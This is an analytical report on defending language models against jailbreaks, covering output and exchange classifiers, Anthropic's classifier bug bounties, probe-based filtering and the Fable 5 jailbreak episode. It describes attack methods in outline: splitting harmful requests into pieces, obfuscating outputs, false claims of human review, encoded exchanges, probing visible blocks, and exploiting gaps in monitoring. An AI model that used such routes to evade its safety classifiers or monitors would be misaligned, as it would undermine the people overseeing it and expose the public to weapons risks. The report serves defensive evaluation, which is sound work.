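All the detectors described so far in this section classify the prompt, which an attacker can disguise in many ways. An output classifier checks the model's answer, which must contain harmful information to be useful to the attacker. Instructions for making a nerve agent mention much the same substances and steps whichever jailbreak produced them, so an output classifier should need fewer examples of each new jailbreak.

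In Fomin's comparison with existing products, Llama Guard caught 97.4% of plain harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks, often missing harmful subjects when they were disguised. Checking the model's output is attractive because an answer to a disguised request often makes the harmful subject visible again. In the first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the output classifier stopped many well-known universal techniques, and the input classifier caught attempts to get around the output classifier.

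Piet and colleagues' active monitor provides some of the strongest evidence for this argument. It starts from harmful answers, and it caught more than five times as many successful prompts from the two unfamiliar automated methods as their prompt-reading detector did. But it also tests each suspicious prompt with other harmful requests, far more checking than a live output classifier can do while a user waits.

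Checking a model's answers helps only if the classifier can recognise harmful ones. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) reports a test in which OpenAI's moderation tool checked both the requests to a Llama model and its answers. One kind of automated attack still succeeded more than half the time, and the refusal rate for harmless questions that sound alarming increased significantly. The moderation tool covers broad kinds of harm, so a classifier trained on detailed examples from one domain might do better.

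Attackers can also disguise the answer, so Cunningham and colleagues switched to an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. This classifier also had an advantage against attacks that hid the request, because the model often had to reassemble the request in its answer, where it was easier to detect.

Human red teamers tested the exchange classifier and an older system that used separate input and output classifiers. They found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, so the rate per query roughly halved. With counts this small, they would have found two or fewer vulnerabilities about one time in five even if the exchange classifier were no better than the older system. The exchange classifier also used a larger model to read answers than the old output classifier did, and cost about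 50% more to run, so some of the improvement may come from the larger model.

The argument for judging answers is probably stronger for chemical weapons than for cyberattacks. A detailed recipe for a nerve agent is dangerous whoever asked for it, but a defender testing her own network may need the same code as a criminal. Kramár and colleagues note that harmful cybersecurity requests closely resemble common and valuable defensive work, and the same seems true of the answers. An output classifier would still have to judge what the user intends to do with the code, and an attacker can lie about that in a new way each time.

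### Attacks designed against the defence

Attacks adapted to a particular defence have defeated many defences that looked strong on fixed tests, including twelve recent ones in a study that Fomin cites. A filter that recognises every known family can still fail against an adaptive attacker, who looks for what it misses. Fomin warns that good results on withheld datasets don't show that a classifier can resist such an attacker, and recommends separate adversarial testing. Kramár's team reports that its methods did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, although Google considered the probes useful enough to deploy as one of several protections.

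Zhang and colleagues obtained a better result. They assumed the attacker had full access to both the model and the detector, and the detector still caught 85% of the adapted jailbreaks on Vicuna, an older open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. But they designed these attacks themselves, and outsiders with more time or different ideas might find better ones.

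## Bug bounties and the two generations of Constitutional Classifiers

People who design both a defence and the attacks on it can easily miss what a determined outsider would try. Since the summer of 2024, Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It has published two generations of these classifiers, and much of the difference between them comes from what testers found.

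### Training a classifier from written rules

Unlike a rapid response, which starts from a jailbreak that somebody has used, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) starts from a description of the harm, written as a constitution that lists forbidden and allowed content. The version for chemical weapons forbids help with obtaining, making and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals, but allows the chemistry of baking, batteries and fireworks. It also counts requests for a fake ID as allowed, because this classifier covers only one subject and the model's own refusal training has to handle the others.

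A language model without refusal training then writes requests and answers for every category. The team expands this set by translating the examples, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several of these changes. For its first prototype, the team also had a model write new attacks based on descriptions of known techniques. Observed jailbreaks therefore influence the training data from the start, but they only change the form of content that the constitution has already defined.

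Adding harmless examples generated from the allowed list improved robustness by over 40%, probably because a classifier that recognises harmless chemistry can have a stricter threshold without blocking more of it. The team also found that it could reduce false alarms by expanding the allowed list to include subjects the previous version had wrongly blocked, then retraining.

The team left the automatically written attacks out of its next version because the accompanying harmless examples were too close to the forbidden categories and made the training data noisy. Sangfor deliberately includes borderline harmless examples, but it checks their labels against criteria written for each threat. Such examples probably help only when their labels are reliable.

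The system has an input classifier and an output classifier. The output classifier rescores the answer after every token (a word or part of a word) and stops it as soon as the score is too high, so users can read while the model writes. In a test with 10,000 attacks, 1.17% still produced something harmful before the classifier cut the answer off.

Anthropic first tried training the main model on successful attacks from red teaming. The training did not carry over reliably across settings, for example from ordinary text to code, which is one reason the team turned to separate classifiers.

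### The first bounty

Anthropic ran the first test through HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties. About 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405. Of these, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for getting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. Anthropic told them how the system was built.

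An automated grader compared each answer with answers from a model without safeguards, and passed it if it contained at least half as much relevant detail. For most of the programme, participants could revise a report once after learning which answers had passed. A real attacker would get no such feedback and often couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one.

The participants submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions. Nine reports answered more than six at the half-detail standard. When the team required as much detail as a model without safeguards would give, no report answered more than five, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. Anthropic still paid $95,000 because rewards rose with the number of questions answered.

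The often-quoted figure of over 3,000 hours is the low end of an estimate. The team estimated about 4,720 hours from usage logs, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. It calibrated the estimate with participants' self-reported hours, which may be too high.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, too much for use in a product. The result shows that a strict enough classifier can withstand months of skilled attack, which was uncertain at the time, but it is little evidence of whether a classifier that customers would tolerate could do the same.

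One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause turned out to be a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had correctly flagged an answer. Cunningham and colleagues later warned that infrastructure bugs had also acted as jailbreaks in their own red teaming.

The best reports mostly took advantage of the grader. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that scored points through length. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers would have been much less useful to an attacker than one would expect from their scores. The result also depended heavily on the choice of questions. Over 30 reports answered the easiest question, and only four answered the hardest.

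To estimate how much partial success helps an attacker, the team modeled a project with many steps, all of which must succeed. It assumed that a step works 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. Based on its most successful participant, it gave the attacker a 60% chance of a fully detailed answer at each step and a 40% chance of a half-detailed one. Each step would then work 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 77% of the time. Over ten steps, the attacker would succeed 7% of the time, compared with 60% for someone using an unguarded model. Over 50 steps, the attacker's chance would be about 2 in a million, compared with about 8% with an unguarded model.

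The size of that gap depends on assuming that one failed step ends the project. The team acknowledges that non-experts would probably recover from some errors by asking again, and if they could do so easily, most of the advantage would disappear.

### A version that customers could tolerate

For a second version, the team extended the allowed list, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model. It tested this version with machine-generated jailbreaks. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 86% of them succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them, and no single technique got answers to all ten test questions.

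The test data included 5,681 attempts that used techniques missing from the training data, and the output classifier did better on these than on familiar techniques. The team offers two reasons. A new disguise for the question is not necessarily new to a classifier that reads only the answer, and the unfamiliar techniques tended to make the model's answers worse, which also made them look more suspicious. This supports judging answers, although the classifier would lose the second advantage if a disguise left the answer intact.

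The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They also raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The effect on chemistry conversations was larger. On 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, the classifiers blocked 3.4% in addition to the 3.6% that the model itself refused. On a set of very difficult chemistry questions, the false positive rate was 26%. Larger classifiers made fewer such errors, which suggests the smaller ones did not understand the chemistry well enough.

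### A week of public attacks

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to break a demonstration version that blocked questions about chemical weapons. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions. On the third day, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

According to Anthropic's account, 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours making more than 300,000 attempts in the demonstration. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, because it needed parts of the answer fed in for the last question. It paid the four a total of $55,000. Anthropic's later statement that a "bug bounty program" had found one universal jailbreak must refer to this demonstration,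 since the first bounty found none.

Anthropic estimates that the four successful participants each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Those who had answered seven questions needed at least three more hours for the eighth, so even a good strategy had to be changed for a new question. The sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the automated grader.

Anthropic also argues that the successful jailbreaks gave worse answers than an unguarded model, earning about 69% as many points in total across the eight questions. But participants moved on as soon as they passed a question, so the scores may reflect where they stopped more than how good their jailbreaks could have become. On the second question, the jailbreaks scored higher than the unguarded model, 4.8 points to 4.4.

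Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants got feedback from the grader on how they were doing, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a live service it could have retrained them. But the demonstration was also short, and since every success came in the last two days, another week would probably have brought more.

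### Two weaknesses and one repair

In May 2025, Anthropic ran another invite-only bounty, on an unreleased version of its classifiers that guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak and gave previous participants first access (Anthropic, 2025). Just before releasing Claude Opus 4 that month, it reported that the bounty and other red teaming had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and that it had a remedy for each.

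Government specialists found some of the weaknesses. Anthropic gave testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute unguarded versions of its models, its documented vulnerabilities and the classifiers' live scores. The testers discovered that a false claim of human review could get a request past an early classifier, which Anthropic patched. They also built a universal jailbreak that encoded the harmful exchange. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the underlying weakness, because blocking that one attack would have left similar ones working. Anthropic considers bounties better for getting many varied reports, and expert teams better for finding complex attacks that require deep technical knowledge.

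Cunningham and colleagues sorted the attacks that still worked on the first generation into two classes. Reconstruction attacks split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces spread through a longer text, so the input classifier misses it. Output obfuscation attacks have the model disguise its answer so the output classifier misses it, sometimes by giving an answer that makes sense only alongside the question.

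Both exploit the fact that each classifier saw only half of the conversation, so the team moved to the exchange classifier described in the previous section. It checks the prompt alone, then checks the whole exchange in batches of tokens as the model writes. When the model reassembles a split request, the result tends to look like the ciphers the classifier had already learned to block.

The team did this without special training, by giving its ordinary input classifier the answers as well. In this case, the testers' findings led Anthropic to change what text the classifier received. More examples of each attack might never have had the same effect.

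The vulnerability counts discussed in the previous section only weakly favoured the new design. The time needed to find a universal jailbreak also favoured it. Participants found four attacks that got the older system to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and these took 27 hours on average to find. They found one such attack on the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours. One case isn't enough to estimate how long the next would take. The two systems also guarded different models, although the team doubts that this affected the comparison much.

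### Cutting the cost

To reduce the exchange classifier's 50% compute overhead, the team used the two-stage design described in the first section, in which a smaller classifier selects the traffic that a stronger one processes. The first classifier was about a third of the size of the second, which processed only about 10% of traffic. The first stage therefore used 0.33 units of compute for every 0.1 used by the second, or about 77% of the total.

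This version used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. The newer model in the second stage alone cut compute threefold, so the two-stage design and other improvements contributed a further factor of about 1.8.

Since the first stage now accounted for most of the computation, the team replaced it with a linear probe, which reads activations that the guarded model already produces. In the team's example, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

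A probe that judges unfinished answers is hard to train because the labels describe whole conversations. If two conversations open with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% for that paragraph. The team reduced this problem by giving most weight in training to the points where the probe is most confident of harm. The shared opening then has little effect on training. This weighting also heavily penalises confident false alarms in harmless conversations, which is appropriate because a false alarm would cut off the user's answer. The team also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not trigger the probe.

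The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red teamers whose work was not in its training data. This is stricter than holding out random prompts, because a classifier can learn one person's habits. However, everyone in these tests was probably attacking similar questions. The probe almost matched the classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

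The probe and the classifier also made different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. The final system sends an exchange to the Haiku classifier when the probe flags it, then bases the decision on both scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe's. The team chose the best weights for each pair on the test data, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

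### How the final system performed

The final system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Red teamers made about 198,000 attempts to break it over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. The team defines a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that answers more than five of the eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. No attack answered all eight questions at that standard.

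| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Compute, relative to the first system | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both separate classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

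The clearest gain is the saving in compute. The final system uses over 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. In a month of shadow deployment in December 2025, the probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic for further checking.

The gain in robustness is less certain. If the final system were exactly as vulnerable as the first one in the table, 198,000 queries would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%. If it were as vulnerable as the two-stage system, that chance would be nearly half. Anthropic also changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions between the earlier and later campaigns, so participants did not face quite the same task.

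The final system refused 0.05% of live queries, about a third less than the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured on live traffic for their own version of the older design. Anthropic describes the 0.05% rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but that earlier figure is an increase in refusals across a small sample of conversations, so the two are not comparable. The two intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

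Anthropic's statement that no red teamer has found a universal jailbreak applies to the final system. Expert attackers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and substantial effort. Bounty participants had sent that system 569,000 queries without finding a jailbreak that matched an unguarded model on all eight questions. A bounty in which no one finds a universal jailbreak is therefore limited evidence about what a well-equipped attacker could do.

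### The standing programme

Anthropic now keeps a bounty open all year on HackerOne. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak of the classifiers on its most advanced deployed model. Participants apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and receive free access through a separate model name, which they may use only for authorised red teaming. Anthropic also runs occasional contests on classifiers it has not yet released.

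The maximum reward has risen from $15,000 in 2024 to $35,000. In 2025, when it was $26,000, Anthropic calculated that a jailbreak that took 50 hours would earn its finder about $520 an hour. At $35,000, it would earn $700 an hour. That is a good rate for a skilled tester, but criminals and governments might pay more, so the programme relies partly on participants who would rather report a jailbreak than sell it.

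The programme's stated aims are to find universal jailbreaks, assess the safeguards continuously, test whether Anthropic's monitoring detects vulnerabilities, and give people one legitimate place to report jailbreaks that are already public.

The monitoring test, which counts how many of the participants' successful attacks the monitors catch, probably overstates how well the monitors would catch real attackers. Participants have permission to attack, so they have no reason to hide. They can try the same questions repeatedly from one account, whereas a criminal could spread the attempts over many accounts and mix in innocent requests. The programme page gives no results. Anthropic had just lowered the priority of offline monitoring in its February 2026 risk report, so it is unclear how much weight the company gives this test.

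### How the rules steer what participants find

The programme covers only biological threats, though earlier rounds also included chemical and nuclear weapons. Anthropic opened a separate programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks in July 2026, and OpenAI runs its own bounties. In the biological programme, participants try to get answers to a fixed set of questions that Anthropic supplies, which makes reports easy to grade and compare. But the first bounty showed how much difficulty varies between questions, and an attacker would choose questions based on what they need to know.

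Anthropic also increased the payment for universal jailbreaks and reduced it for narrower ones. This follows from the aims of its stricter protections, which are not meant to stop non-universal jailbreaks or to keep single, commonly available facts from users. But people now have less reason to report a jailbreak that works on two questions, and an attacker could combine several of those. Sharma and colleagues allowed for this by adding up each participant's reports, although the later vulnerability counts were made one attack at a time.

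Participants in Anthropic's bug bounties used to stop once an answer reached half the detail of an unguarded model's, so the company added a 5% bonus for each answer that reached 75%. This gives participants a reason to show how much a jailbreak can extract. Anthropic also began to share sample questions with their grading criteria, and found that reports improved. When counting vulnerabilities, the team excluded accounts with few refusals, because some people may have been using the free access for other work.

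Bug bounty participants may not publish their findings without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed the vulnerabilities, and may not describe the classifiers. These confidentiality rules keep working attacks from criminals, who might try them on other companies' models, but also from those companies' defenders, unless Anthropic shares the attacks with them. Anthropic may use all submissions indefinitely for research and model development.

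The rules are also designed for an attacker who lacks expertise and needs help with many steps. But CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic found five cases in which working scientists' activity could have supported biological weapons development. Anthropic could not say that they intended harm. It banned the accounts and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. A trained scientist can check answers and may need only a few, so a universal jailbreak would be less useful to her than to a beginner. Anthropic found these cases by investigating how people used Claude, and a contest with preset questions would be unlikely to reveal them.

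A bug bounty on classifiers also can't reveal where they are switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access, and outside vendors had vetted them, often too loosely to stop even an unskilled attacker. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so offline monitoring missed these chats too.

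Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people had sent on the platforms in that period, and it flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Nearly all came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful could have had both harmful and legitimate uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. But it also concluded that other undiscovered gaps of this kind were now more likely. During the same period, it was offering bounty hunters tens of thousands of dollars to get past classifiers that did not cover contractors on these platforms.

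## The Amazon report on Claude Fable 5 and the classifier that followed

A jailbreak reported through a bug bounty usually stays private between the finder and the developer until the developer has fixed the safeguard. In June 2026, a report by Amazon researchers about Claude Fable 5 reached the US government, and Anthropic withdrew the model from all customers three days after releasing it. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on 1 July with a new classifier.

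### Release and first complaints

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers that redirect risky requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on these safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), more than 1,000 hours of testing, including an external bug bounty, had not produced a universal jailbreak.

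Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, said the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, but in less than 5% of sessions on average. Some users fared much worse. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 passed his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. In an informal test on the site seconds0.pages.dev, Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43 of 120 harmless exam questions. They blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology but only 11 of the 15 on virology, and none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The average can be low despite results like these because most people presumably ask about neither security nor biology.

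### Pliny's claim

Shortly after the release, Pliny the Liberator, the anonymous jailbreaker behind the L1B3RT4S collection, claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny said a method using several AI agents had extracted useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. Pliny posted screenshots and what was supposedly the model's system prompt.

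Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. A spokesperson said that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, a known weakness of nearly all language models. The spokesperson added that the classifiers work separately from the model's refusals. Anthropic said some of the answers did not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce dangerous content.

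Pliny has a point in calling this a jailbreak. Anthropic defines jailbreaks as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards, and it counts training the model to decline as one of those safeguards, so talking Fable 5 out of a refusal fits the definition. Anthropic's reply addresses a different question, whether Pliny got past the classifiers, and the evidence that SecurityWeek describes doesn't show that. Fable 5's classifiers don't cover psychological manipulation, so an answer on it would only have had to get past the model's own refusals. The answers that came from another model may be a sign that the classifiers worked, if that model was Opus 4.8.

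But Anthropic was judging its own product, and SecurityWeek mentions no outside check of the screenshots or the usage review. A log review also finds only bypasses the reviewers' tools recognise. The supposed system prompt matters least, since Anthropic publishes its system prompts and does not treat their disclosure as a cybersecurity risk.

### The directive and the suspension

Anthropic received an export control directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. *Fable's Return and Fallout* attributes the directive to the US Department of Commerce. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, although the government had not ordered a general shutdown. Its other models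 stayed available. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the American use of export controls on advanced AI.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence from the government and understood the concern to be a jailbreak. It described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and said this had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. In a fuller account on 30 June, Anthropic named Amazon's researchers as the source and added that Fable 5 had in one case written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. It still considered the bypass minor because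 weaker models could do the same.

On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, at first on Anthropic's own platforms.

Posts on social media claimed that a second shutdown followed on 2 July. This is unconfirmed, and the better evidence is against it. *Fable 5 Is Back, and Developers Are Stress-Testing It* (Harvey, 2026), published that day on the technology site eWeek, describes the model as back with new guardrails. Anthropic's early July post on its safeguards also describes Fable 5 as available to all users globally.

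### What the new classifier does

Anthropic trained the new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report, and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, Anthropic says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead.

The repair took up to 18 days, from the directive to the lifting of the controls, while Anthropic's plan from 2025 allowed one to ten days for most classifier adjustments. The difference is weak evidence that the training itself was slow, because Anthropic also reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government during that time and could not restore the model until the government agreed.

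Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them "extraordinarily strong". Press accounts of this verdict, such as *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026), also rely on Anthropic. The verdict covers both the old and the new safeguards, so it does not show how much the new classifier added.

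The 99% figure measures how often Fable 5 itself doesn't answer. The share of people who get no help may be much lower, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and produce the same exploit demonstration. Someone who sends the reported request today could therefore get much the same help from the weaker model, unless it refuses. This is consistent with Anthropic's aim of withholding only what Fable 5 can do and other widely available models can't.

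### The safety margin

Anthropic's classifiers sort cybersecurity requests into four categories. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits or testing a network by breaking into it, are part of normal security work but dangerous in the wrong hands. Fable 5's classifiers should block both categories. Low-risk dual uses include finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find. Benign uses, which the classifiers should allow, include debugging, analysing logs and fixing simple flaws.

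Anthropic's safety margin consists of requests that it blocks even though they are probably harmless. It includes a large part of the low-risk category and some benign requests. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, so the model answers only requests that look very clearly safe.

A margin protects against jailbreaks as well as ordinary mistakes. A hypothetical classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and truly dangerous requests usually score above 70. Blocking everything above 60 would catch them, but a disguise that lowers scores by 25 points would bring a dangerous request from 80 down to 55 and get it through. If the developer instead blocks everything above 30, the disguised request is still blocked. The disguise then helps only with requests that would otherwise score between 30 and 55, and few of those are dangerous. But the lower threshold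 also blocks honest users' requests that score between 30 and 60.

A wider margin doesn't help if an attacker can disguise a dangerous request so well that it scores 10, because the classifier lets it through at either threshold. The split-request attacks on the first Constitutional Classifiers were closer to this kind of complete disguise.

Anthropic uses the safety margin to distinguish three grades of jailbreak. A minor jailbreak gets a request past the classifier, but the request falls within the margin, or sometimes among the ambiguous cases, and is unlikely to do harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour. Anthropic usually rates these low to moderate in severity because an attacker needs more than one kind of help. A universal jailbreak, the most serious grade, could help an attacker at every step.

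Anthropic calls all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by 30 June minor, including Amazon's, which would probably rank at the bottom of Anthropic's draft severity scale. The label fits the exploit demonstration less well than the rest of the report, because exploit development is on Anthropic's list of high-risk uses and the company says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The demonstration counts as minor only because every other model Anthropic tested could write the same code.

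### What "over 99%" shows about other techniques

The figure covers one known technique, and Anthropic has not published how many attempts it tested or how much they varied. If the classifier blocked every attempt, Anthropic would have needed about 300 attempts to be 95% confident that the true block rate was above 99%. A test that repeats Amazon's wording with small changes would also be much easier to pass than one in which skilled people try to get the same result in their own way. In RapidResponseBench, even the best filter was weaker against altered versions of known attacks than against the attacks it had learned from.

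The rise in false alarms is indirect evidence that the new classifier learned something broader than a phrase. Anthropic says the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A filter that matched only Amazon's wording would rarely flag such requests. One that reacts to the task itself, searching code for flaws and repairing them, would catch many rewordings of the technique but also many harmless requests, since programmers ask for this every day. The classifier seems to do some of both. Anthropic gives a percentage for the technique it blocks but none for the extra harmless requests it flags, so nobody outside the company can work out the tradeoff between the two.

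Even if the classifier generalised across wordings, it wouldn't protect against a technique aimed at a different task. A jailbreak that gets Fable 5 to write malware, for example, has little in common with a request to repair code, so other classifiers or the model's own refusals would have to stop it.

Outsiders have published little on the July classifier, and the closest thing to an independent test concerned its side effects. After the model's return, some users were convinced that it had become less capable. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the technology blogger paddo (2026), recounts that the benchmarking group BridgeBench reran its tests and found that the model was unchanged but that the classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

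Outside red teamers have tested the successor, Fable 5.1, more thoroughly. Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours and 6,500 requests trying to get a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, and failed. All four exploits it obtained involved a second, weaker model. Anthropic also reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. But Fable 5.1 is a newer model with revised safeguards, so these results can't be credited to the July repair. And 74 hours is not very long compared with Anthropic's biology bounty, where the one serious attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

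### The weaker model behind the filter

Fable 5's classifiers hand requests over to Opus 4.8 instead of ending the exchange, so the service's safety depends partly on Opus 4.8. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic for the first time ran its attack evaluations with the production safeguards switched on, so the results include these handovers. The tests mostly cover attacks on agents, where the attacker tries to make the model take a harmful action.

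In one coding test built by Gray Swan, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 answered the other 369, with no successful attacks. A stronger automated attacker had 64% of its requests downgraded to a fallback model. All its successes came from the fallback model's answers, and none from the 2,826 answers by Fable 5.1. In a computer-use test, 21 of the 29 successful attacks ran on a fallback model.

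paddo concludes that the safety mechanism has become the weakest link. The comparison is less damning than it looks, because the classifier picks out the most suspicious requests and sends exactly those to Opus 4.8, which therefore faces harder cases. A fairer comparison comes from Anthropic's alignment tests. With its fallbacks, Fable 5.1 measured slightly worse than Mythos 5.1, the same model with more permissive safeguards, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. A developer could avoid this by refusing outright when a classifier is very confident of harm and handing over only the doubtful cases, though it would then need the classifier to tell the two apart.

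The notice that users see also helps attackers, who learn from it that the classifier has fired and can rephrase and try again. Anthropic knew this at launch, when it hid the safeguards for one category, requests about developing advanced language models. It explained on its developer account that visible safeguards "can be probed", so they have to be robust, while hidden ones can be narrower, with very few false positives. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the explanation on his weblog. Anthropic later called the hidden version "the wrong tradeoff" and made those blocks visible too. Honest users need the notice, since without it a developer whose request went to a weaker model would not know why the answer was worse.

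### False alarms from July to November

Anthropic promised in June to refine the new classifier, and it has reported large reductions in false alarms with each model since.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Cybersecurity safeguards | Blocks, by Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Widest safety margin of any launch so far | All safeguards together trigger in under 5% of sessions |
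| 1 July | Fable 5 | New classifier for the reported technique | More harmless coding requests blocked, no figure given |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Finding vulnerabilities in source code allowed | About 60% fewer interventions per session for some users |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | Penetration testing and exploit generation still blocked | About 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1 |

The September figure comes from Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), which links the change to complaints from developers, some of whom wanted to rely less on Claude because of the interventions. The November figure comes from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The two reductions probably aren't quite on the same scale, since one counts interventions per session and the other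 counts blocks across three products in early testing. If they were, multiplying them would leave about 16% of the original interventions.

The baseline is also unclear. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 compares that model's false positives with those of Fable 5 "at launch". The July classifier had since increased false positives, so programmers who used Fable 5 in July and August may have seen a larger improvement than the comparison suggests.

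Part of the September reduction in blocks came from a change in policy. Fable 5 was meant to block the discovery of vulnerabilities that other widely available models couldn't find. Fable 5.1 allows everyone to look for vulnerabilities in source code, as Opus 5 does. Most of what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June was therefore allowed two months after Anthropic trained a classifier to stop it. Requests to write exploits still go to Opus 4.8. The policy change reduces blocks without making any classifier more accurate, and Anthropic has not separated its effect from that of better training.

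Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at cyberattacks, and its safeguards still trigger more often than those of Opus 5. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks in fields such as computational biology, physics simulation and formal proofs, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to its cyber safeguards. The size of the gap is quite uncertain, because each score has a standard error of about two points and the 5.1-point gap is slightly less than twice the standard error of the difference. Anthropic also says that the gap reflects "earlier, less precise" safeguards, so customers may see a smaller drop in performance than the benchmark suggests.

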